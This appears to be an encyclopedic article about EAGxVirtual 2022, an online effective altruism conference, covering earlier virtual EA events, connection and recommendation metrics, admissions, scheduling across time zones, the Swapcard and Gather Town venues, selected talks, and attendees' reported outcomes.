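# EAGxVirtual 2022: the online effective altruism conference of October 2022

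## Effective altruism conferences and their move online, 2020–2021

EAGxVirtual 2022 was a free online conference for people interested in effective altruism, held on 21–23 October 2022. EA Anywhere, an online group for people without a local group, hosted it with support from the events team of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and almost 900 people joined, according to *Progress Open Thread* (2022). It was the second EAGxVirtual. The first took place in June 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic.

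Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and act on the results. The charity CEA runs the movement's main conference series, EA Global. A second series, EAGx, takes the "x" in its name from TEDx. Conferences in both series last two or three days and offer talks, workshops and one-on-ones (short private meetings between two attendees).

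CEA's own staff choose the content, decide on admissions and handle production for EA Global. Community members do all of this for EAGx, with money and support from CEA, including access to its event app. CEA describes this division in the questions and answers on its event pages, including *EA Global* (2020). EA Global is mostly for people who have a solid understanding of EA ideas and are already taking significant action on them. EAGx is primarily for people who know the core ideas, want to learn what to do with them, and live in or come from the region where the conference takes place. An online EAGx has no region, so it can drop the last condition.

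### The first online conferences

CEA had planned an EA Global in San Francisco for March 2020, but cancelled it as the pandemic spread and ran an online event, EA Global: Virtual, on 21–22 March instead. CEA streamed four hours of video a day for anyone to watch, at times chosen with the United States and Europe in mind. Registered attendees could also hold one-on-ones in a virtual meeting room in the networking app Grip.

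The staff had little time to prepare, and the results were mixed. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) counted 456 active users in the app and judged that it had met about half of its goals. Survey respondents reported making an average of 4.4 new connections, compared with 9.6 at EA Global London in 2019, and the share who made at least five fell from 80% to 37%. Still, 89% of respondents said they felt welcome.

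EAGxVirtual followed on 13–14 June 2020. EA groups in Berlin, Leipzig and Hamburg organised it with the German organisation effektiv-spenden.org and CEA, and EAGx organisers from other countries contributed. Attendees chose what to pay, with a suggested price of $40 and a minimum of $5, and CEA expected to admit most applicants who were not completely new to EA. The event focused mainly on one-on-one meetings but also had talks and question sessions, including one with the philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of the movement, which was posted on the EA Forum as *Toby Ord Q and A 2020*.

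This second attempt went much better. CEA reported 1,424 attendees from 57 countries, which made it the largest EA conference yet. The organisers of the 2022 edition later put the number of countries at 60. On the Grip app, 1,389 active users made 10,456 connections and held 2,495 meetings. CEA had aimed for 700 one-on-ones. Half of the survey respondents reported a minor change of plan, and over a third said they had changed their mind about something.

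Angela Aristizábal attended the event from Colombia and learned through it that people in EA cared about improving institutional decision-making. She later applied successfully for a position at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. The organisers of EAGxVirtual 2022 described her experience when inviting applications for their conference. This is a single case chosen for promotion, so it doesn't show how often attendees had similar outcomes.

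CEA found that attendees were about as willing to recommend the June conference as earlier in-person events, but made fewer new connections. A member of CEA's staff added that the difference was mainly in the number of new contacts, and that online attendees were not much less likely to make at least one important connection. CEA concluded that online events were "normally not quite as good" as in-person ones but worth running, because they cost less and more people could attend. CEA has put the cost of its conferences at between $500 and $2,000 per person, with catering and audio-visual services among the large expenses.

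### What CEA's two measures record

Both halves of that comparison rely on post-event surveys. CEA defines a new connection as someone the attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour. It estimates an event's total by multiplying the number of attendees by the average number of new connections that survey respondents report. In *CEA update Q2 2021* (2021), CEA said it made connections its key measure because they lay behind most of its strongest case studies, accounted for most of the impact recorded in a survey of highly involved members, and were generally what attendees named as the most valuable part of an event.

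The estimate is probably too high for any event, because the most active attendees are also the most likely to fill in the survey. In *CEA's events team* (2021), CEA said it expected a larger error online because fewer online attendees complete the survey and their participation varies more. One may spend the weekend in meetings while another watches a single talk. In early 2022, a commenter raised a separate objection with CEA, that the measure counts all connections equally, whether or not anything comes of them. The events team largely agreed and said it was working on ways to capture what connections led to.

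The second measure is likelihood to recommend (LTR), the average of survey respondents' ratings, from 1 to 10, of how likely they are to recommend the event. SEADS, a group of volunteer data analysts in Switzerland, examined the surveys for CEA. Seven in-person conferences in 2018 and 2019 had LTR scores between 8.21 and 8.63. EAGxVirtual 2020 scored within that range, at 8.44, and EA Global: Virtual scored below it, at 7.82. Ratings also varied more online. The standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around the average, was 1.84 for EAGxVirtual 2020 and 2.17 for EA Global: Virtual, while no in-person event exceeded 1.71.

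The meaning of a high LTR score is less clear. For the in-person conferences, SEADS found that answers about community, such as whether people felt welcome and how many new people they met, correlated more strongly with LTR than answers about talks or logistics did. However, its models explained only 13% to 21% of the variation in LTR, and the analysis could not establish causation. LTR also did not correlate well with overall satisfaction, which surprised CEA. An online event with the same LTR score as an in-person one may therefore have benefited its attendees less.

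The survey also reached only part of the audience. SEADS's breakdown by gender included 350 respondents from EAGxVirtual 2020, about a quarter of the 1,424 attendees.

None of this applies to the 10,456 connections in the Grip app, which are contacts that users made in the software. Nobody asked whether those users would feel able to request a favour. At CEA's average for past online events, 4.4 survey-reported connections per attendee, 1,424 people would have made about 6,300 connections. Comparing the app's figure with survey estimates for other conferences would therefore greatly overstate how many connections people made at EAGxVirtual. Swapcard, the app CEA used by late 2021, also had a connection feature. Rohin Shah, an attendee who worked at the AI company DeepMind, complained in a comment on Grimes's *Join EA Global* (2021) that the feature mostly left people uncertain what being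 "connected" meant.

### From Reconnect to London, 2021

CEA used its next large online conference, EA Global: Reconnect, on 20–21 March 2021, to test whether more meetings and fewer talks would close the gap. It had about two hours of content a day and left the rest for conversation. Applicants had to show that they had already used EA ideas in their career, studies or donations, and the organisers pointed newer people to the EA Fellowship Weekend a week later, according to *Apply now for EA Global Reconnect March 20 21*. The weekend was also wholly online and was for current and past members of EA reading and discussion programmes, according to *EA Fellowship Weekend*.

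At Reconnect, 851 people logged in to the app and survey respondents reported five new connections on average, more than at any CEA event in 2020. The LTR score was 7.7, down from an average of 8.3 the year before. CEA wrote in *CEA update, Q1 2021* (2021) that it was "a bit disappointed" and hoped this would be one of the last events at which "Zoom fatigue" was a major factor.

In-person events returned that summer, beginning with the EA Picnic in San Francisco on 11 July 2021, which had 191 attendees. Respondents made an average of 4.6 new connections, about the same as at the online conferences, although CEA had aimed for at least 50% more than at Reconnect. The picnic lasted one day, and the number of connections people make evidently depends on an event's length and size as well as on whether it is held in person.

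Full-scale in-person conferences returned with EA Global London on 29–31 October 2021. CEA received more strong applications than it had places for, so it raised the venue's capacity at short notice from about 500 to about 1,000. It also added a free online programme for people who could not come. Online attendees could ask speakers questions during the streamed keynotes, join 24 rounds of speed meetings, and go to a reception and an after-party in Gather Town, a browser-based space where people move an avatar around and talk to whoever is nearby.

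About 900 people attended in person and 630 online. CEA's estimate of new connections works out as follows:

- In person: 900 × 10.24 new connections each ≈ 9,200
- Online: 630 × 2.41 new connections each ≈ 1,500
- Total: roughly 10,700

Online attendees made up 41% of the total and accounted for 14% of the connections. This was far fewer connections than CEA staff had expected before the event, when they tentatively estimated that 850 online attendees would make four each, or 3,400 in total.

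Even allowing for survey bias, the online total for new connections is well below the in-person total. CEA gave the response rates as 74% in person and 39% online. In the extreme case that everybody who skipped the survey made no new connections, the in-person total would fall by about a quarter, to 6,800, and the online total would fall to about 600. The true totals are presumably somewhere between these and the original figures.

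| Event | Format | Attendance | New connections per respondent | LTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global: Virtual, March 2020 | Online | 456 (active app users) | 4.4 | 7.82 |
| EAGxVirtual, June 2020 | Online | 1,424 | – | 8.44 |
| EA Global: Reconnect, March 2021 | Online | 851 (app logins) | 5 | 7.7 |
| EA Global London, October 2021 | In person | about 900 | 10.24 | 9.1 |
| EA Global London, October 2021 | Online side | 630 | 2.41 | 8.1 |

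London's in-person LTR score of 9.1 was a record for CEA. The online score of 8.1 still seems respectable, and it was higher than Reconnect's, even though Reconnect's respondents made twice as many connections. CEA was later more critical of the online side. In February 2023, Ollie Base of the events team replied to ES and Agarwalla's *Proposed improvements to EAG(x) admissions process* (2023). He recalled that online attendees had reported "feeling on the sidelines" and had made a quarter as many connections as the people at the venue.

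The earlier online conferences, with averages between 4.4 and 5, are a better guide to what an online conference can achieve than London's 2.41, though Reconnect's figure comes from an unusually committed audience. During the London weekend, online attendees could see only one another's profiles in the app, as Grimes, who announced the online option for CEA, told a worried applicant. They could not find and book meetings with the 900 people at the venue, who already had full schedules. CEA's staff were also dividing their attention, and admitted that they had not optimised the online side. At a wholly online event, everyone is available in the same way and the organisers have nothing else to run. CEA's events team drew a similar lesson and said it would rather run online and in-person conferences separately.

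### In what sense 2022 was a first

Many in-person events had resumed by the time EA Anywhere announced its conference. CEA planned three EA Globals and at least six EAGx conferences for 2022, in cities including Oxford, Boston, Prague and Singapore. The organisers acknowledged this in *Save the date* (2022) but argued that demand for meeting online was still high. They made the same case on the conference's page, *EAGxVirtual 2022* (2022), citing people who could not attend in person and people who preferred the online format.

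An earlier EAGxVirtual, in June 2020, had been a substitute for in-person conferences. EAGxVirtual 2022 was the first edition held after in-person conferences had resumed, and therefore the first that people could treat as an addition to them.

When the organisers opened applications, they wrote that a year had passed since "the last entirely virtual conference", but they did not name it. They probably meant the online side of EA Global London in October 2021, or were counting loosely from March 2021, when Reconnect and the EA Fellowship Weekend were held wholly online. The London event fits the date best. It was half of a hybrid event, but CEA had called it a "concurrent virtual event", and at least one commenter had described it as separate from the conference at the venue. The March 2021 events took place about nineteen months before the October 2022 conference, and EAGxVirtual 2020 more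 than two years before. CEA had also said it would support an online Student Summit in 2022, but if that went ahead, it was less than a year earlier.

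## Organisers, admissions and attendance in 2022

The organisers announced EAGxVirtual 2022 on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board, on 24 June 2022. They planned to open applications in early September. The exact opening day is unclear, but one applicant later recalled applying on 11 September. On 13 October the organisers posted an update on speakers, times and the virtual venue. Applications closed at 8:00 UTC on Wednesday 19 October. The forum post initially gave the deadline as the 17th, but the organisers corrected it after a reader noticed a different date in the organisers' email.

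The conference began at 17:00 UTC on the Friday, so anyone who applied at the last moment had 57 hours to hear back, register and start requesting meetings.

### The organising team

Sasha Berezhnoi, who runs EA Anywhere as community director, announced the conference and wrote the October update. Berezhnoi also goes by Alex, and both names appear in the conference's posts. In *Progress Open Thread*, for example, Sasha Berezhnoi started the discussion and Alex Berezhnoi answered a question a little over an hour later.

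Alex, Jordan, Dion, Amine, Marka and Ollie signed the October update by first name only, without stating their roles. Three of them apparently returned for the 2023 edition, for which the team listed Berezhnoi as event lead, Dion Tan as content lead and Amine Challouf as stewardship lead. They may have had the same roles in 2022. The team also asked attendees to volunteer as moderators, emcees and chat managers.

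Ollie was almost certainly Ollie Base, who led CEA's Community Events Programme. The programme supported EAGx conferences and gave grants for smaller events, usually retreats. In *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, an analysis from July 2023, Base estimated that he spent about 256 hours on EAGx conferences in the second half of 2022. There were at least five, so he averaged roughly 50 hours or less on each. Other CEA staff also contributed time, but the fact that the person in charge spent only a week or so on each conference suggests that the community teams did most of the organising.

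Berezhnoi, a co-founder of EA Russia, had been active in EA since 2018 but had not attended an in-person conference before 2022 because of visa restrictions and travel costs. Berezhnoi's first EA conference was the previous edition, EAGxVirtual 2020, which led to the organising work. Before that conference, Berezhnoi barely knew anyone in the movement abroad. The 2020 organisers matched attendees with "ambassadors", more experienced members who could advise them.

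Through those meetings, Berezhnoi got feedback on ideas for new ventures, worked out a strategy for a national group after talking to two other attendees, and heard about a fellowship in Geneva, which Berezhnoi later joined. About a dozen people from developing countries turned out to have the same difficulties in building a local community. In 2023 Berezhnoi added that the conference had led to six months of work with a mentor.

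Berezhnoi told this story to encourage applications, and most attendees probably gained less. But it helps explain the plans for 2022, which included a large ambassador programme and a particular focus on people who could not travel.

### Goal and theme

In June the organisers said that many of the people they most wanted to help had recently discovered EA through introductory reading groups, online courses or professional groups. These newcomers were unsure how to act on what they had learned and did not know which organisations and opportunities existed. The main goal was to help attendees find their next steps wherever they lived, and to strengthen ties within the community. The organisers therefore wanted speakers working on concrete projects, and planned to point attendees to specific opportunities.

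The organisers added the theme "Transcending Boundaries" in September. The boundaries included language, travel restrictions, not knowing about opportunities, and people's own ideas of what they could achieve. They wanted to explore how people from very different cultural and economic backgrounds could contribute, and promised practical content relevant outside Western countries too.

One commenter welcomed the June announcement on behalf of people who can't easily travel to the United States or Britain. Another pointed out that EA conferences were now planned on five continents. That shortens the journey for many people, but a conference on the same continent can still require a visa and an expensive flight, as Berezhnoi's experience suggests.

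The plan also depended on experienced members attending, so that newer members could get advice from them. Experienced members had less need of the event, since by 2022 they could meet one another in person again. The organisers asked them directly to state on their profiles what they could help with, to encourage first-time attendees to get in touch, and to be generous with their time.

None of the announcements included a numerical target, although CEA had set one for the 2020 edition. The 2022 goal is harder to check, because someone would have to ask attendees afterwards whether they had found a next step and taken it.

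### Who could attend

Admission was free, whereas the 2020 edition had charged at least $5. The organisers expected applicants to be familiar with key EA ideas, but finishing an introductory course or reading one book on the subject was enough, and they urged anyone who was unsure to apply. In June they had advised complete beginners to sign up for the Introductory EA Program by 24 July, so that they would finish it before the conference. The conference page, *EAGxVirtual 2022*, also says that CEA's conferences generally have a minimum age of 18. CEA used to admit younger people with a chaperone, but stopped because of its insurance policy.

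Some people questioned the need for an application. A commenter on the June announcement thought that having to apply, and to commit to the whole event, would put off people who feared rejection, doubted their experience or were shy. They suggested opening the talks and question sessions to everyone and requiring an application only for workshops, office hours (drop-in sessions with experts) and organised networking. CEA had done something similar at EA Global: Virtual in March 2020.

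The question came up again in September, during a forum debate about Open EA Global, a proposal for much more open admission to CEA's main conferences. One user asked why an online event needed applications. A CEA staff member was not certain of the standard for EAGxVirtual, but guessed that applications were meant to let organisers turn away people who had caused problems at past events or seemed likely to. The user accepted this as a good reason, but said that some of the application questions felt more like a test of loyalty to EA.

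Screening makes sense for one-on-ones, because everyone admitted to the app can contact other attendees privately. There is less reason to screen people for talks, which they can watch without contacting anyone. Berezhnoi told someone who had missed the deadline that recordings would go on CEA's YouTube channel, and by 4 November they were there for anyone to watch. This gave the June commenter part of what they had asked for, though people watching the recordings could not put questions to the speakers.

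The application process also caused delays. One person who applied on 11 September was still waiting a month later. The team had explained by email that it had many applications to process. When the October update invited more applications, this person asked in the comments whether to apply again. The registration email came on 15 October, six days before the conference. Another attendee, who had been accepted but had heard nothing about the event app, learned that the team was processing registrations by hand.

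These two cases suggest that the team was short of time to process applications rather than short of places. But they are only two cases, and other applicants may have heard back much sooner. The public record has no figures for rejections or typical waiting times.

The organisers relaxed the admission rule for the 2023 conference. In their *Save the date* post in May 2023, they said they would not base admission on previous involvement in EA or knowledge of it. When Berezhnoi opened applications on 20 September, the team said it intended to approve most of them and called the policy "as close to the proposals of Open EA Global as we can get". The organisers set no cap on numbers and accepted applications until the night before the conference.

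This only partly answered the critics. Beginners no longer had to show that they knew the ideas, and nervous applicants could expect to get in, but everyone still had to fill in a form and wait for a decision.

Most other EAGx conferences kept the older approach, and people continued to object to it. In July 2023 Base, under the name Ollie Rodriguez, published a survey analysis titled *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?* (Rodriguez 2023). Vara Raturi raised a related objection in a comment on it, arguing that questions about EA kept out talented people who work on the same problems without belonging to the movement, such as an AI safety researcher who had never taken an EA course. Base replied that CEA's events often accepted such people and that involvement in EA was far from the only consideration. If so, the stated criteria may have discouraged some people who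 would have been admitted.

### Applications and attendance

The organisers published three sets of figures for the 2022 conference.

| Date of post | People | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2022 | More than 600 applications | More than 60 |
| 22 October 2022 | "Almost 900" joined | – |
| 23 May 2023 | 900 participants | 75 |

The first row counts applications, including any that the team later rejected and any from people who didn't attend. Almost 900 people joined, so a large share of them probably applied in the last six days. If nearly everyone had to apply, there were at least 250 or so late applicants.

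The meaning of "joined" is less clear. Berezhnoi posted the figure at 13:49 UTC on the Saturday, less than 21 hours after the conference began and with a day and a half still to go, so it cannot be a count of everyone who took part over the weekend. It may well be the number of people who had registered. The 900 participants in the May 2023 post are probably the same count, rounded up.

CEA evidently had two headcounts. In *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, Base put the cost of EAGxVirtual at about $50 to $80 per person, depending on whether he counted everyone who had registered or only those who were online for at least a few hours. He did not give either headcount, but the two costs show roughly how they compare. If the total cost is the same in both cases, then:

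- Active attendees ÷ registered attendees ≈ $50 ÷ $80 ≈ 0.63
- If 900 people registered, about 560 were active
- If 900 people were active, about 1,440 had registered

The first reading seems more likely, because for 1,440 people to register, applications would have had to more than double in the six days before the deadline. Base's two costs are rounded, so the number of active attendees could be anywhere from about 480 to 660. No published totals for registrations and active users are available to check this estimate.

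Even so, the conference was fairly large for an EAGx. The five in-person EAGx conferences that Base analysed from the second half of 2022, in Australia, Singapore, Berlin, Rotterdam and Berkeley, had 3,568 attendees in total, an average of about 714. EAGxVirtual was above that average if we count the 900, but probably below it if we count only people who were online for a few hours. The lower figure may be the fairer comparison, because in-person attendees have usually travelled to the venue and are likely to stay for much of the weekend.

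The 2022 edition had about 37% fewer attendees than the previous one, which had 1,424. The drop is not surprising, since people could now choose an in-person conference instead. Berezhnoi expected 1,000 to 1,500 participants for the 2023 edition, based on the earlier editions.

However, the number of countries represented rose from about 60 to 75. A smaller crowd would normally come from fewer countries, so this is some evidence that the 2022 conference reached further. Free admission may have helped. People in countries with in-person conferences may also have stayed away while people elsewhere still came, which would reduce attendance without reducing the number of countries. The organisers did not test either explanation.

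In October the organisers had described the conference as one of the most geographically diverse EA events ever, based on the countries of their applicants. The final count of 75 countries supports this in one sense, but it does not show how evenly participants were spread across them. In theory, 826 of the 900 participants could have lived in a single country, with one person in each of the other 74, though the real distribution was surely more even. It is also unclear whether participants "from" a country lived there or held its nationality, which matters because members of the movement often move abroad to study or work.

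The October update included a map of where applicants came from, but its text gave no numbers for individual countries or regions. The organisers also said that the conference would be the first for many attendees, but did not say how many. No regional breakdown of the final attendance was found, so the share of participants from outside Europe and North America, the figure most relevant to the conference's theme, is unknown.

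## The programme and the online venues

The conference ran from 17:00 UTC on Friday 21 October to 23:59 UTC on Sunday 23 October. Friday had group meetups and an opening session. On Saturday and Sunday, sessions began at 8:00 UTC, and there was a break from 3:00 to 8:00 UTC on Sunday. The weekend programme therefore covered up to 35 hours: 19 from Saturday morning until the break, and 16 after it. The local times in four cities were:

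| | UTC | Manila | Delhi | London | Bogotá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference opens | Fri 17:00 | Sat 01:00 | Fri 22:30 | Fri 18:00 | Fri 12:00 |
| Saturday sessions begin | Sat 08:00 | Sat 16:00 | Sat 13:30 | Sat 09:00 | Sat 03:00 |
| Break begins | Sun 03:00 | Sun 11:00 | Sun 08:30 | Sun 04:00 | Sat 22:00 |
| Sunday sessions begin | Sun 08:00 | Sun 16:00 | Sun 13:30 | Sun 09:00 | Sun 03:00 |
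| Conference closes | Sun 23:59 | Mon 07:59 | Mon 05:29 | Mon 00:59 | Sun 18:59 |
| Weekend programme between 08:00 and 23:00 local time | – | 17 hours | 19.5 hours | 28 hours | 25 hours |

The timetable suited London best and Manila worst. Someone in Manila who kept normal hours missed the opening and about half of the weekend programme. The timetable suited Bogotá better than Delhi, even though sessions began at three in the morning in Bogotá, because they continued through the whole local day.

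These hours are only a rough guide, because the organisers may have scheduled more sessions at some times of day than at others. They said they would try to make the keynotes accessible from different time zones, and that people could watch recordings of anything they missed. One-on-ones were easier to arrange, since they only needed a slot that suited two people. For example, Manila is 13 hours ahead of Bogotá, so a meeting at 20:00 in Manila is at 07:00 in Bogotá.

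The following year's conference started earlier. *Curious about EAGxVirtual?* (Rodriguez, Berezhnoi and Dion, 2023), which answers questions from prospective attendees, mentions a workshop for first-timers at 15:00 UTC on the Friday. That is 20:30 in Delhi and 23:00 in Manila, which is late but more manageable than 01:00.

### Swapcard, Gather Town and virtual reality

Swapcard was the main platform, and attendees used it for most scheduled activities. They browsed the agenda, registered for sessions and watched talks there. They also filled in a profile with their work, interests and expertise, which others could search when deciding whom to meet. They could then request a one-on-one or small group meeting and send messages, including after the conference.

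The organisers planned to give attendees access a week early so they could book meetings before the weekend. Ander Morgan, a first-time attendee, recalled in *Progress Open Thread* guidance to focus on one-on-ones. CEA's general advice for its conferences is to set priorities beforehand but leave time for rest and spontaneous conversations.

Gather Town was for spontaneous conversations. The organisers worked with EA Gather Town, an online space that members of the movement can use year-round. It had spots for private conversations and rooms that people could book for group meetups. Ollie Base met someone there who had assumed the space existed only for the conference and said they would probably visit again.

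The speaker Seth Baum described a conversation in Gather Town that began without anyone having to find a profile or send a request. People from Moscow, Australia, India and Tanzania, and a student in Costa Rica, came up to Baum's avatar and started talking. Baum thought they might have known about the talk on Ukraine and nuclear war. Baum's one-on-ones came mostly through Swapcard.

In *10 whacky ideas spawned from eagxvirtual 2022*, an attendee complained that Gather Town was slow when many people were present and wanted a lighter version. The complaint was about Gather Town in general, so it doesn't establish that the space ran slowly during the conference.

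The plans also included sessions led by EA Virtual Reality, a group that meets using VR headsets. The organisers described both Gather Town and virtual reality as optional extras for people who wanted to try something other than live streams and video calls. No attendee who posted in the progress thread mentioned the VR sessions, and no figures were found for how many people used either venue.

### Formats and subjects

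The organisers announced these formats:

- talks and workshops
- question sessions and fireside chats, which are informal interviews with a guest
- career stories, in which people describe how they came to their work
- office hours hosted by EA organisations
- lightning talks, which are very short talks, given by attendees
- group meetups and icebreakers, and meetups that attendees arranged themselves in Gather Town

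The organisers pointed out in *Save the date* that an online conference need not mirror an in-person one, and on the *EAGxVirtual 2022* page they asked in particular for content that only the online format made possible. Most of what they announced would have worked just as well in a conference centre. The exceptions were mainly the online venues and the live chat where viewers could comment during a talk.

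Attendees' accounts confirm that talks, workshops, office hours and meetups took place. Some office hours followed talks, so people could question the speaker in a smaller group. The conference also had its own office hours, where people discussed on Friday how much EA demands of its members. No attendee who posted in the thread described a lightning talk or a career stories session.

The organisers promised content from across EA's cause areas, the problems that members of the movement work on, but did not announce any formal tracks. The programme seems to have been a mix of topics. In mid-October the organisers listed confirmed speakers from seven organisations, among others:

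- Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start nonprofits
- GFI Asia, part of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal products
- Manifold Markets, a site where users bet on future events
- Spark Wave, which creates software companies
- the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing
- the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)
- CEA itself

They also named five speakers: Spencer Greenberg, Seth Baum, Varun Deshpande, Ben Garfinkel and David Manheim. Only Baum can be matched here to a particular talk. *Speaking Engagements*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's list of talks by its staff, lists it under 22 October. Attendees mentioned eight other sessions with an identifiable subject.

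| Subject | Session | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | "Ukraine and nuclear war risk" | Seth Baum |
| AI safety | "Will AI be an Existential Risk: An Intro to AI Safety Risk Arguments" | Not named |
| Food and farmed animals | Talk on alternative proteins | Not named (Good Food Institute) |
| Climate | Session where an attendee discovered Giving Green, which recommends climate charities | Not named |
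| Starting a charity | "How and Why You Should Start a High-Impact Nonprofit" | Steve Thompson |
| Mental health | Talk on Vivid, a personal growth app | Gidi Kadosh |
| Mental health | Mental Health Meetup | Not named |
| Writing | "How to Write Well" | Shakeel (surname not given) |
| Writing | Introductory workshop on the EA Forum | Not named |

This list is incomplete, and it favours sessions that people liked enough to write about. Five of the nine sessions were about skills, careers or personal wellbeing rather than a particular world problem, which fits the organisers' aim of helping newer members find their next steps. None of the nine was specifically about global health or poverty, two of EA's main concerns, although Thompson's advice would apply to charities in those fields.

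*10 whacky ideas*, written by an attendee, reports a remark that there was not much content on mental wellness. The remark may have been about the EA Forum, because the attendee adds that such content gets lost among "many other posts". If it was about the conference, it was at most partly right, since the table has two sessions on the subject.

Tristan Williams, who also attended, thought some talks were for people who knew much less about EA. This was probably hard to avoid, since Williams met people with long experience of EA as well as someone who had first heard of it that month.

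### What three of the speakers argued

Thompson's talk was partly about whether the viewer should found a charity. One attendee, Christopher Strahle, took from it that people generally can't tell whether they are suited to founding one until they try. Strahle added that Charity Entrepreneurship's application process is quite good at judging this and that applicants get feedback. Applying is therefore an easy way to find out. Thompson was recruiting for the programme, which is a reason for some caution about how well the process predicts success.

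The rest of the case can be pieced together from a reading list that accompanies the talk, Charity Entrepreneurship's *2025 Resources* (2025). The list is later than the conference, but it links to the recording and probably follows the talk's main themes:

1. Charitable projects differ enormously in how much good they do. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects achieve far more than the typical one, so the choice of project matters a great deal.
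2. Founders should compare ideas by expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up) and by cost-effectiveness. They should also look for good evidence and work out a theory of change, the chain of steps from the charity's activities to the intended result.
3. They should look at the limiting factor rather than the size of the problem. A disease may affect millions of people, but a new charity could run out of funding or suitable staff long before it reaches most of them.
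4. They should consider how the charity might accidentally cause harm.

The first step supports choosing carefully more clearly than it supports founding a charity. If a few projects do most of the good, most new charities will do far less good than the best ones, and some people could do more by joining or funding an existing charity.

The talk on alternative proteins addressed why donors should support a field in which companies already hope to make money. According to a summary by Per Ivar Friborg, an attendee, the Good Food Institute does not expect the market to solve every problem on its own. The main example is fundamental research, which companies are unwilling to pay for even though it could lead to the better products they need.

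This is a standard economic argument. A company that pays for basic research often cannot stop competitors from using the results, so there is good reason to think that companies will spend too little on research. The argument does not show that a donation to alternative proteins does more good than a donation elsewhere, which also depends on how likely the research is to succeed and how much animal farming the resulting products would replace. The institute knows this field well but also promotes it, so its view of the funding gap is not neutral.

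Baum spoke about the risk that the war in Ukraine would lead to nuclear war. No transcript of the talk was found, but Baum had written about the same risk seven months earlier in *Early reflections and resources on the Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022). Baum argued there that the probability of nuclear war is inherently difficult to estimate because it depends on complex geopolitics, much of the relevant information is secret, and the only precedent, the Second World War, took place in circumstances that no longer exist.

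The situation in Ukraine was also changing so quickly that an estimate could be out of date within a day. Baum gave the example of Robert de Neufville, a former colleague with a strong forecasting record. In mid-February 2022, de Neufville's estimate of the probability that Russia would attack Ukraine fell from 65% to 25% in one to three days, as tensions seemed to ease. Russia invaded on 24 February. A 25% chance is substantial, so the invasion doesn't prove the lower estimate was unreasonable. But anyone who made plans using the figure from a few days earlier would have assumed a much higher risk. The October talk may have gone well beyond this argument, since the war had changed a great deal by then.

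### AI safety and governance

AI safety seems to have been one subject among many. Only one of the nine sessions in the table was about it, and GovAI was the only one of the seven announced organisations that worked mainly on AI. The introductory session was about whether AI poses an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. An attendee posting as Alex_Z gave the session's title but not the speaker's name.

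Alex_Z was struck by a comment in the talk's live chat. As Alex_Z remembered it, another viewer wrote that aligning AI with humans is no different from aligning humans with each other, and that people need to get better at both. Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue the goals that people intend. Alex_Z wondered whether a broader field, covering both humans and other agents, might produce ideas that AI researchers would otherwise miss.

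The comparison has some merit. Employers and voters also have to rely on others whose aims may differ from their own and whose work they can't fully check. But "no different" goes too far. People share many basic motives, are roughly equal in ability, and are restrained by laws and reputations. None of this necessarily holds for an advanced AI system. However, developers can train and test an AI system in ways that nobody could use on a person.

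Two of the announced speakers might also have spoken about AI. Garfinkel worked at GovAI, and Manheim has written about both AI and pandemics. However, the organisers gave no titles for their talks in the October announcement, and none of the attendees who posted in the thread mentioned either of them, so it is uncertain what they spoke about or whether both took part. Speakers did not always talk about their usual subjects. Baum gave at least two talks on AI earlier in 2022, according to GCRI, but spoke about nuclear war at EAGxVirtual.

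AI came up in conversations too. Base reported that a colleague had helped someone who was building a local AI safety community. They looked up professors who might help start a research hub, and discussed how to get computer science doctoral students interested. *10 whacky ideas* describes a discussion about how people should face the end "with dignity" if advanced AI destroys humanity.

### The recordings

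Berezhnoi had promised to post recordings of the talks, workshops and fireside chats in the week after the conference, but did not post a playlist until 4 November, 12 days after the conference ended. Berezhnoi said that it contained all the talks but did not mention workshops or fireside chats, so it is unclear whether "talks" included them.

Even so, this was fairly quick compared with EAGxRotterdam, whose team was still processing videos and getting speakers' permission on 18 January 2023. Charlotte Darnell of CEA explained that delay in a comment on *2022 EA conference talks are now live* (Nathan and Darnell, 2023), a post that announced recordings from seven conferences, including EAGxVirtual. Of the eight talks the post highlighted, six were from the three EA Globals, two were from EAGxBoston and none was from EAGxVirtual.

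Nathan and Darnell recommended the recordings to people who had not attended, and to attendees who had been in one-on-ones during the talks. Attendees in Manila or Delhi could also use them to catch up on sessions held in the middle of the night. Charity Entrepreneurship still had the recording of Thompson's talk at the top of its reading list in 2025. Williams, though, got more from office hours and one-on-ones than from the talks.

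## What attendees reported and what followed

The main public record of what people gained from the weekend is *Progress Open Thread*, which Berezhnoi started on the EA Forum on the Saturday afternoon. Berezhnoi invited attendees to post if they had learned something useful, changed their plans or had a really good meeting, partly to inspire others. Eleven other people replied, including Seth Baum, who had spoken at the conference; Ollie Base of CEA; an organiser who thanked the volunteers; and someone who had missed the application deadline. The other seven were ordinary attendees, fewer than 1% of the almost 900 people who joined.

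No full retrospective by the organisers, LTR score or survey response rate appears to be public, but Base surveyed attendees a few months later and published some averages.

### What attendees posted

Shreyans Chordia knew only one or two people in the movement before attending this, his first EA conference. Chordia left with 10 to 15 contacts he would feel comfortable asking for a favour, which is CEA's test for a new connection, and also found a possible collaborator on a farmed animal welfare project.

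Ander Morgan wanted to learn about operations, the administrative work that keeps an organisation running, and sent meeting requests to people who did it. Many replied, and Morgan got more from each meeting than he or she had expected from all of them combined. The people Morgan met suggested joining Pineapple Operations, a database of people interested in such work, and applying for career coaching from EA Pathfinder. A few days after joining the database, Morgan received an invitation to apply in a closed recruitment round. Morgan admitted having little to offer in return, so the meetings depended on experienced people giving their time generously, as the organisers had asked.

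During the weekend, Christopher Strahle and Alex_Z applied to Charity Entrepreneurship after Steve Thompson's talk, and Chordia applied to a programme run by BlueDot Impact, which offers courses in fields such as biosecurity. Alex_Z also had a one-on-one with Thompson. CEA reported in its review of 2022 that 13 of Charity Entrepreneurship's 64 top-scoring candidates had come through EA Global or EAGx conferences, but neither Strahle nor Alex_Z returned to the thread to say what happened to their applications.

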